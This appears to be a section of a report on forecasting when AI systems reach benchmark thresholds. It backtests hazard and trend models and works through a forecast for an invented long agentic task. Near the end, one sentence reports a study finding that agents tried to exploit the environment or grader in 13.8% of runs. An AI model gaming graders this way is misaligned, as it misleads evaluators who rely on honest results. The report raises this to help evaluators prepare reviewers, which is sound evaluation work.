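The rest of this section presents a calculation made for this report. It uses ten benchmarks scored out of 100 and applies the same 80% threshold to all of them, because choosing a separate threshold for each would make it easy to favour one method. Nobody registered the 80% threshold before the results came in, though, so the test is less protected against such bias than a real forecast would be.

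| Benchmark | Launch | First score of 80% or more | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | November 2019 | December 2024 | 61 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | September 2020 | March 2023 | 30 |
| MATH (competition problems) | March 2021 | August 2023, using code | 29 |
| OSWorld (using a computer, agentic) | April 2024 | Not by December 2025 (72.6%) | over 20 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software, agentic) | August 2024 | By December 2025 | at most 16 |
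| Cybench (security, agentic) | August 2024 | By December 2025 | at most 16 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | Mid-2026, corrected problems | about 19 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Not by November 2026 (74.2%) | over 22 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (games, agentic) | 2026 | By September 2026 | under 9 |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding software, agentic) | May 2026 | Not by October 2026 (18.5%) | over 5 |

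The dates for OSWorld, Humanity's Last Exam and ProgramBench are those of the last scores used here, so these three benchmarks are censored. The ARC-AGI-3 date depends on the scaffold, since the score with the standard scaffold was only 62.7%.

The ten tests are well known and had dated scores available, and most have been the subject of published forecasts. They are not a random sample. Two of the slower tests from Steinhardt's contest, video recognition and adversarial CIFAR-10, are missing because they lacked later dated scores, so the lifetimes in the table are probably shorter than average. A larger sample would need leaderboard histories, which Akhtar and colleagues call for in future work.

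### A constant hazard against a trend in scores

At the end of 2022, three of the ten benchmarks existed and none had reached 80%. They had been open for 37, 27 and 21 months. The estimated hazard is therefore

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{0}{37+27+21}=0,$$

which predicts that AI will never reach 80% on any of them. It had done so on all three by the end of 2024, so the log score is minus infinity. A common correction adds half an event, which gives a hazard of $0.5/85=0.0059$ a month and a 13% chance of reaching 80% within two years. The Brier score is then $0.87^2$, or about 0.75, three times as bad as saying 50% for everything.

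The rival method converts each benchmark score $s$ to log-odds, $\ln[s/(1-s)]$, and assumes that the log-odds rise at the same steady rate on every benchmark. Scores on MATH rose from 6.9% at launch to 50.3% in June 2022, a gain of 2.61 in log-odds over 15 months, or 0.174 a month. At that rate, MATH scores would have reached 80% around February 2023, six months before they did. MMLU scores, which were about 68% in June 2022, would have reached 80% around October 2022, five months before they did.

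The trend was roughly right about the other two benchmarks but badly wrong about ARC-AGI-1. Language models had scored 0% in 2020, and the log-odds of zero are undefined, so the trend can't be extrapolated from that score. Even if they had reached 1% by the end of 2022, the trend would give only about 40% in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%.

By the end of 2024, the constant-hazard model had three events to learn from. The three older benchmarks had taken 61, 30 and 29 months, and the four newer ones had been open for 8, 4, 4 and 1 months. The new estimate is

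$$\hat\lambda=\frac{3}{61+30+29+8+4+4+1}=\frac{3}{137}=0.022\ \text{per month}.$$

The chance that an open benchmark reaches 80% in 2025 is then $1-e^{-12\times0.0219}$, or 23%, whatever its current score.

MATH's rise to 84.3% in August 2023 gives a slower trend of 0.148 a month in log-odds, or 1.77 a year. The probabilities come from treating the error in the predicted log-odds as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. For example, OSWorld stood at 24.5%, or −1.13 in log-odds. Adding a year of the trend gives 0.65, or 66%, and the assumed error gives a 23% chance that the score is above 80%.

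| Benchmark | Score at end of 2024 | Hazard model's chance of 80% | Trend's predicted score | Trend's chance of 80% | Actual score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 23% | 66% | 23% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 23% | 94% | 91% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 23% | 76% | 41% | 82% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 23% | 65% | 22% | 40.7% |

The hazard model has a Brier score of 0.32 and a log score of −3.5, while the trend has a Brier score of 0.12 and a log score of −1.5. Halving the assumed error leaves the trend's Brier score at 0.12, and doubling it raises the score to 0.15, so the trend's better result doesn't come from setting the error to 1.

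The trend's predicted scores were off by 12.5 percentage points on average. Predicting no change would have been off by 30 points, and the median answers in the AI Digest survey were off by 10. The trend, a one-line formula, did nearly as well as several hundred informed people, though they had to commit to their answers in advance.

The comparison is a little unfair to survival models, because the constant-hazard model doesn't use the score and a better survival model would include it as a covariate. But this is mainly a reason to use the score, which the trend already does. Three events were also too few to estimate the covariate's effect reliably.

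### The record rule

The rule that the best of $n$ results is still the record after the $m$th with probability $n/m$ can be used to forecast whether a record will be broken. It can't be used to forecast when a benchmark will reach 80%, because it doesn't account for the size of records. After the first eight systems in METR's time horizon series, the rule gave an $8/26=31\%$ chance that the record would survive to the 26th. It also predicted about 1.1 new records among the next 18 results, but there were at least five.

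*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found the same kind of failure in much larger data, including 10,439 algorithms applied to 385 AI tasks. Records were more frequent than the rule predicts, and they came in bursts. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one tended to take. Yin and Wang attribute this pattern to radically new methods, each of which opens up a series of smaller improvements that eventually run out.

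If $q$ results have come since the last record, their model gives the chance of no new record in the next $w$ results as roughly

$$\frac{n}{n+w}\times\frac{q}{q+w}.$$

The first factor is the $n/m$ rule. The second makes a new record more likely soon after the last one. When the eighth result in METR's series appeared, three results had come since the last record, so the chance that the record would survive the next 18 results was $8/26\times3/21$, or about 4%. The new formula gave a 96% chance of a new record, which did occur, compared with 69% under the old rule. This is only one outcome, in a series already known to contain many records. The formula is also meant for long series, and it fails immediately after a record, when $q$ is zero.

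Yin and Wang also found that the number of records varied much more between similar tasks than it would if records were independent. Early bursts and stalls in record-setting had lasting effects. A forecaster should therefore be more confident in a record forecast for the next few results than for the next hundred.

### Testing the hazard on individual tasks

Benchmark averages are a poor substitute for first solves, but two suites allow a rough task-level test. AI systems had solved nine of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in FrontierMath by October 2025 and 17 by January 2026. The number still open fell from 39 to 31 in about three months, which implies a constant hazard of

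$$\frac{\ln(39/31)}{3}=0.077\ \text{per month}.$$

The hazard gave a good forecast over two months. The model predicts about four more solves by March, and there were three. The forecast over eight months was very poor. The model predicts that 54% of the 31 problems would still be open by September, but GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem in the corrected set by then.

Epoch's corrections explain some of the later solves, but at least nine of the problems still open in March needed no correction, and AI had solved all nine by September. Under the constant-hazard model, each had a 37% chance of being solved in those six months. If the solves were independent, the chance of all nine being solved would be about 1 in 8,000, which would be overwhelming evidence against the model. But if one strong release would solve either all nine or none, the chance would be 37%, which is hardly evidence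 against it. The actual chance is between these two figures and can't be determined from the solve dates alone.

Releases clearly did matter. GPT-5.2 Pro's single run in January produced half of all the first solves in those three months.

On ProgramBench, the agentic example, AI resolved one of 200 tasks in the first week, so the estimated hazard was $1/200$ a week. At that rate, we would expect about 20 more solves over the next 22 weeks, for a total of 21. Claude Opus 5.5 alone had resolved 37 by 12 October, so the point estimate was too low. With only one solve to estimate the rate from, the 95% interval for the rate gives forecast totals from about 1 to 90. That range contains the outcome but is too wide to be much use.

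### How many first solves a proper test would need

Four benchmarks in one year are enough to identify a very bad model, but not to tell which of two reasonable models is better. The four tests also weren't independent, since o3 had set the starting scores on both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. Moving the cutoff back by one month, to just before o3, would lower the trend's forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 from 65% to 12%. The actual score was 40.7%, so including o3 changed the forecast from much too low to much too high.

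A standard calculation shows how much data would be enough. With $d$ independent first solves, the standard error of the logarithm of a constant hazard is about $1/\sqrt d$. To detect a ratio $r$ between the true hazard and a method's prediction, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs

$$d\approx\left(\frac{2.8}{\ln r}\right)^2.$$

If first solves come in groups of $g$ per release, and solves within a group have correlation $\rho$, the required number rises by a factor of $1+(g-1)\rho$. The last column of the table assumes groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, which makes the factor 5.5.

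| Difference to detect | Independent first solves needed | First solves needed in groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard wrong by a factor of 2 | 16 | 90 |
| A hazard wrong by 25% | 160 | 870 |
| A Weibull shape of 1.3 instead of 1 | 70 | 380 |

The 0.5 is a guess, and the Weibull row assumes that every task is eventually solved, so these figures are rough minimums. Telling a good hazard model from a terrible one would take about 90 first solves spread over nine major releases, which is feasible now. Detecting a 25% error would take nearly 90 releases, and by then the early ones may no longer be a useful guide to new ones.

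The data for the first of these tests may already exist, but most of it is not public. Epoch AI's capabilities index draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, which is enough for a much larger version of the score test above. But it uses average scores, so it can't show when a model first solved a particular task. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish results for every question, mainly so that others can check whether the questions work as intended. If evaluators also published the date of each run and included the failures, forecasters could run the task-level test on dozens of benchmarks.

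## A worked forecast for one hard agentic task

Suppose a benchmark requires AI agents to build a database server from a written specification. The server must pass every hidden test, including some that cut the power halfway through a write. Experts estimate that a competent programmer new to the project would need 200 hours. Three leading public systems have each failed 20 times, at up to $1,000 a run, and none of the 60 runs hit a limit. The task is invented, but most of the inputs below come from real data.

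The question, asked on 5 December 2026, is when a public system will first pass all the tests. The number of runs is unlimited, but each run can cost at most $10,000. The other rules are the same as in the FFmpeg statement.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Human working time | 200 hours | Expert estimate |
| Best systems' 50% time horizon today | 70 hours | METR's trend, extended from 40 hours in September |
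| Slope of the success curve | 0.86 | METR's data |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 3.6 months (50% likely), 7 months (30%) or 2.5 months (20%) | Data for the first two, judgement for the third and for the weights |
| Chance that the task is broken, before any runs | 7% | Judgement, based on audits |
| Gain from better elicitation | Horizon 25% longer | Judgement |
| Hazard from comparable tasks | 8% a month | Judgement, based on three benchmarks |
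| Weight on difficulty against comparable tasks | 2 to 1 | Judgement, based on the backtest |
| Chance that a sound task is never solved | 2% | Judgement |

### The chance that the task is broken

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* found major defects in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks, but in only 14.1% of coding tasks. Many major defects don't make a task unsolvable, and this task's reference solution passed all five times its builders ran it, so I put the chance that a defect makes this task unsolvable at about 7%, half the coding figure. It shouldn't be much lower, because a passing reference solution shows only that the grader accepts one correct answer. For example, OpenAI found a SWE-bench Verified test that required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned.

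The 60 failures raise the 7%, but not by much. Most of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs were flawed, but those tasks were short enough for failure to be suspicious. A sound 200-hour task would probably defeat today's systems anyway. METR's curve gives systems with a 70-hour horizon a 29% chance on a task of this length, so a sound task had a 71% chance of surviving. The updated probability is

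$$\frac{0.07}{0.07+0.93\times0.71}\approx 10\%.$$

This counts the 60 runs as a single observation, as if either all three systems could do the task or none could. If the systems were independent, the answer would be 17%. If all 60 runs were independent, a sound task would have gone unsolved about one time in a billion, and we would have to conclude the task was almost certainly broken. Treating the runs as one observation is too strong an assumption, since systems solve some tasks only occasionally, but it is much closer to the truth than treating them as 60 independent runs.

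### A date from the task's difficulty

Let $L$ be the task's length and $h(t)$ the horizon $t$ months from now. The odds that the best systems can do the task are $(h/L)^{0.86}$. Given that today's systems failed, the chance that a sound task is still unsolved after $t$ months is

$$S(t)=\frac{1+(h(0)/L)^{0.86}}{1+(h(t)/L)^{0.86}}.$$

If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 700 hours after a year. Then $S(12)=1.41/3.96$, or 36%, so the chance that the task has been solved by then is 64%.

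The recent trend has held up well. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) used models released up to April to project that AI would reach a work-week time horizon around December 2026. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra has already reached it.

Progress could also speed up. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic could compound as better AI speeds up research further. But Cotra also notes that new ideas get harder to find, so AI has to help researchers more and more just to sustain the faster pace. *METR time horizons now 10x year* forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

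I give the recent trend 50% of the weight, the old seven-month trend 30% and a faster trend 20%. I set the faster trend at 2.5 months, rather than half of 3.6 months, to avoid counting the recent acceleration twice.

### Elicitation and comparable tasks

The 60 runs cost at most $1,000 each, but the question allows ten times as much, and someone may build a better scaffold. I assume the larger budget and the chance of a better scaffold together make the horizon 25% longer than in those runs. That would give today's systems about a 6% chance of solving the task if the task is sound.

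Gains from a new scaffold are easy to overestimate. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. Two modified versions then solved seven of the 83, but the paper doesn't attribute these successes to the modifications. A task with a 10% success rate has a 43% chance of going unsolved in eight runs, so a few later successes would be expected even from the unchanged agent.

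For comparable tasks, I use three hazards:

- On ProgramBench, AI resolved at least 36 of the remaining 199 tasks in the five months after the first solve, or about 4% a month.
- On FrontierMath's Tier 4, the hazard in late 2025 was 7.7% a month.
- On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI reports that the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Treating this as a record of solves gives about 17% a month.

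ProgramBench is the most similar benchmark to this task, but its figure comes mostly from one model. SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are much shorter than this one. I settle on 8%, close to the middle figure.

### Combining the estimates

All but the last row of this table assume that the task is sound.

| Chance of a first solve within | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, horizon doubling every 7 months | 16% | 34% | 66% |
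| Difficulty, every 3.6 months | 33% | 64% | 94% |
| Difficulty, every 2.5 months | 48% | 83% | 99% |
| Weighted average of the three | 31% | 59% | 86% |
| The same with better elicitation | 37% | 64% | 88% |
| Comparable tasks | 38% | 62% | 85% |
| Difficulty and comparable tasks, weighted 2 to 1 | 38% | 63% | 87% |
| After a 10% chance that the task is broken | 34% | 57% | 79% |

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) explains when to average probabilities and when to multiply odds. Averaging is right when exactly one of several cases applies, as with the three doubling times. If two forecasts start from the same 50% prior and use independent evidence, multiplying their odds is right. For forecasts of 30% and 80%, the rules the paper considers give combined probabilities from 55% to 86%.

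The estimates from task difficulty and from comparable tasks aren't independent, because the same few model releases lengthened METR's horizons and solved the benchmark tasks. The agreement between the two estimates is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. Multiplying their odds (using the difficulty estimate before the elicitation gain) would give 22%, 70% and 97%, which would make the forecast look much more certain without any new evidence.

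Other inputs overlap too. The comparable tasks' solve times already reflect the scaffolds and budgets used at the time, so I add the elicitation gain only to the difficulty estimate. Some of the comparable tasks may also be broken, so the final 10% reduction probably double-counts a little. I already use the failed runs in both the chance that the task is broken and the formula for $S(t)$, so they shouldn't lower the result a third time.

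*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that the best way to combine forecasts is undefined without assumptions about how the forecasters' information overlaps. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that averaging log-odds typically beats averaging probabilities on real data, but the two estimates here are so close that the choice of method makes almost no difference. *Forecast combinations* (2022) warns that an average can be poorly calibrated even when every forecast in it is well calibrated, which is a reason to score the combined forecast as well as its parts.

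### The forecast and what moves it

| Outcome | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| First solve by 5 June 2027 | 34% | 18% to 54% |
| First solve by 5 December 2027 | 57% | 32% to 82% |
| First solve by 5 December 2028 | 79% | 54% to 94% |
| Never solved | 12% | 6% to 24% |

The median is about October 2027. The probability of "never" combines the 10% chance that the task is broken with a small chance that AI progress stops or people stop trying.

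I got the ranges for the dated rows by setting the doubling time, the hazard and the chance that the task is broken all to their pessimistic values, then all to their optimistic ones. For the last row, I varied the chance that the task is broken from 5% to 20% and the chance that a sound task is never solved from 1% to 5%. The ranges aren't confidence intervals, and someone with the same data could reasonably publish a number near either end.

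Changing one input at a time shows which matters most for the 12-month forecast.

| Input | Values tried | Chance of a solve within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 7 months to 2.5 months | 43% to 70% |
| Length of the task | 800 hours to 50 hours | 44% to 64% |
| Hazard from comparable tasks | 4% to 17% a month | 50% to 64% |
| Chance that the task is broken | 20% to 5% | 51% to 60% |
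| Gain from elicitation | None to a doubled horizon | 54% to 62% |

The doubling time affects the forecast most. The range for the task's length is a factor of four either way, which also covers a large error in the horizon. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3.

If the 200 hours were a maintainer's estimate rather than a newcomer's, the task might be 2,000 hours long on METR's scale, and the chance of it being solved within 12 months would be about 36%, lower than any figure in the table.

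### Updating after a new model fails

Suppose a new model comes out in early 2027 with a 20% chance of solving the task if it is sound. It fails. The chance that the task is broken rises from 10% to

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.90\times0.80}\approx 12\%.$$

That is a small change because a sound task would usually have gone unsolved too. Failures by stronger models are better evidence that the task is broken. If three successive models had a 20%, 35% and 50% chance of solving a sound task and all failed, the chance that this task is broken would rise to 30%.

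The first failure has a larger effect on the dates. The forecast gave a sound task a 63% chance of being solved by December 2027, and 20 points of that came from the chance that this model would solve it. After the model fails, the chance is $(63-20)/80$, or 54%, which becomes 47% after allowing for the 12% chance that the task is broken. The same calculation lowers the June 2027 forecast from 34% to 19%, but the December 2028 forecast only from 79% to 74%.

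Forecasters should check why the model failed before updating. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues describe a task on which all 18 attempts ended in infrastructure failures before the agents did any substantive work, so those failures are not evidence about AI ability. On another task, agents failed 33 times and typically wrote about 275,000 tokens per failed run, which is much better evidence that the task is hard. When Dan and colleagues had a language model read failed runs and judge whether the agent or the task was at fault, it flagged 54 tasks. Their earlier audit, done without running anything, had missed 39 of them.

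### Updating after partial progress

Now suppose that the failed model's server recovered correctly from every power cut, which no earlier system had managed. I'd guess that a model would reach this subgoal 60% of the time if the task will be solved by December 2027, and 40% of the time otherwise. The ratio of these is 1.5, so the odds rise from 0.90 to 1.35, and the probability goes from 47% back to 57%.

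A bigger update would need evidence that this subgoal was the main obstacle. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) found that partial scores often rise steadily even in runs that never fully pass. The subgoal result is also weak evidence about whether the final grader works, so the chance that the task is broken should stay near 12%. If a forecaster has already raised the estimated horizon because of this model's other results, the forecast already includes some of the 1.5.

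### Reporting the forecast

The published version should include the resolution rules, both tables of inputs and results, the date, and a plan for updates, such as one after each major release. Some omissions are good reasons to distrust a forecast:

- **A single date.** "October 2027" hides a one-in-three chance of a solve by June and a one-in-eight chance that there will never be one.
- **No stated budget.** Success at $1,000 a run and success at $10,000 a run are different events.
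- **A trend extended past the longest measured task, without a wider range.** This forecast is exposed to the same problem, since 200 hours is about five times METR's newest reported horizon.
- **No probability of "never".** The forecast then assumes that the task works.

### What to do before the early end of the range

The forecast gives a 10% chance that the task will be solved by mid-January 2027, about six weeks away. The date is rough because it depends on whether a new model or scaffold appears by then, but it is close enough that the evaluator should start preparing now.

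The easiest step is to test the task again by running the reference solution more times and asking an engineer who hasn't seen it to write a second one. If the grader accepts both solutions, the chance that the task is broken should fall well below 10%. The evaluator should also start building a harder replacement, because if that takes nine months, there is almost an even chance that the current task will be solved first.

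Next, it helps to have the money, scaffold and reviewers ready before a new model is released, because METR typically needs at least one to two weeks for a time horizon evaluation. Reviewers matter because the first apparent success may be false. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents tried to exploit the environment or grader in 13.8% of runs on 20 very long software tasks. At that rate, about eight of 60 runs would include such an attempt.

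If the task is a proxy for a dangerous capability, the developer needs to know when to start building safeguards. Suppose being late would be ten times as bad as preparing unnecessarily. Preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of being late exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the safeguards take six months to build, the chance that the task is solved before they are ready is 34%, so work should start immediately.

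Published safety policies support acting early, though they rarely give probabilities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that these policies often require continuous testing and stronger safeguards as a model approaches a threshold. A threshold can also depend on a forecast. According to Cotra, one of Anthropic's applies if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic has said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has. An evaluator and developer should therefore agree in advance on the probability that triggers each safeguard and on who decides whether the forecast has reached it.
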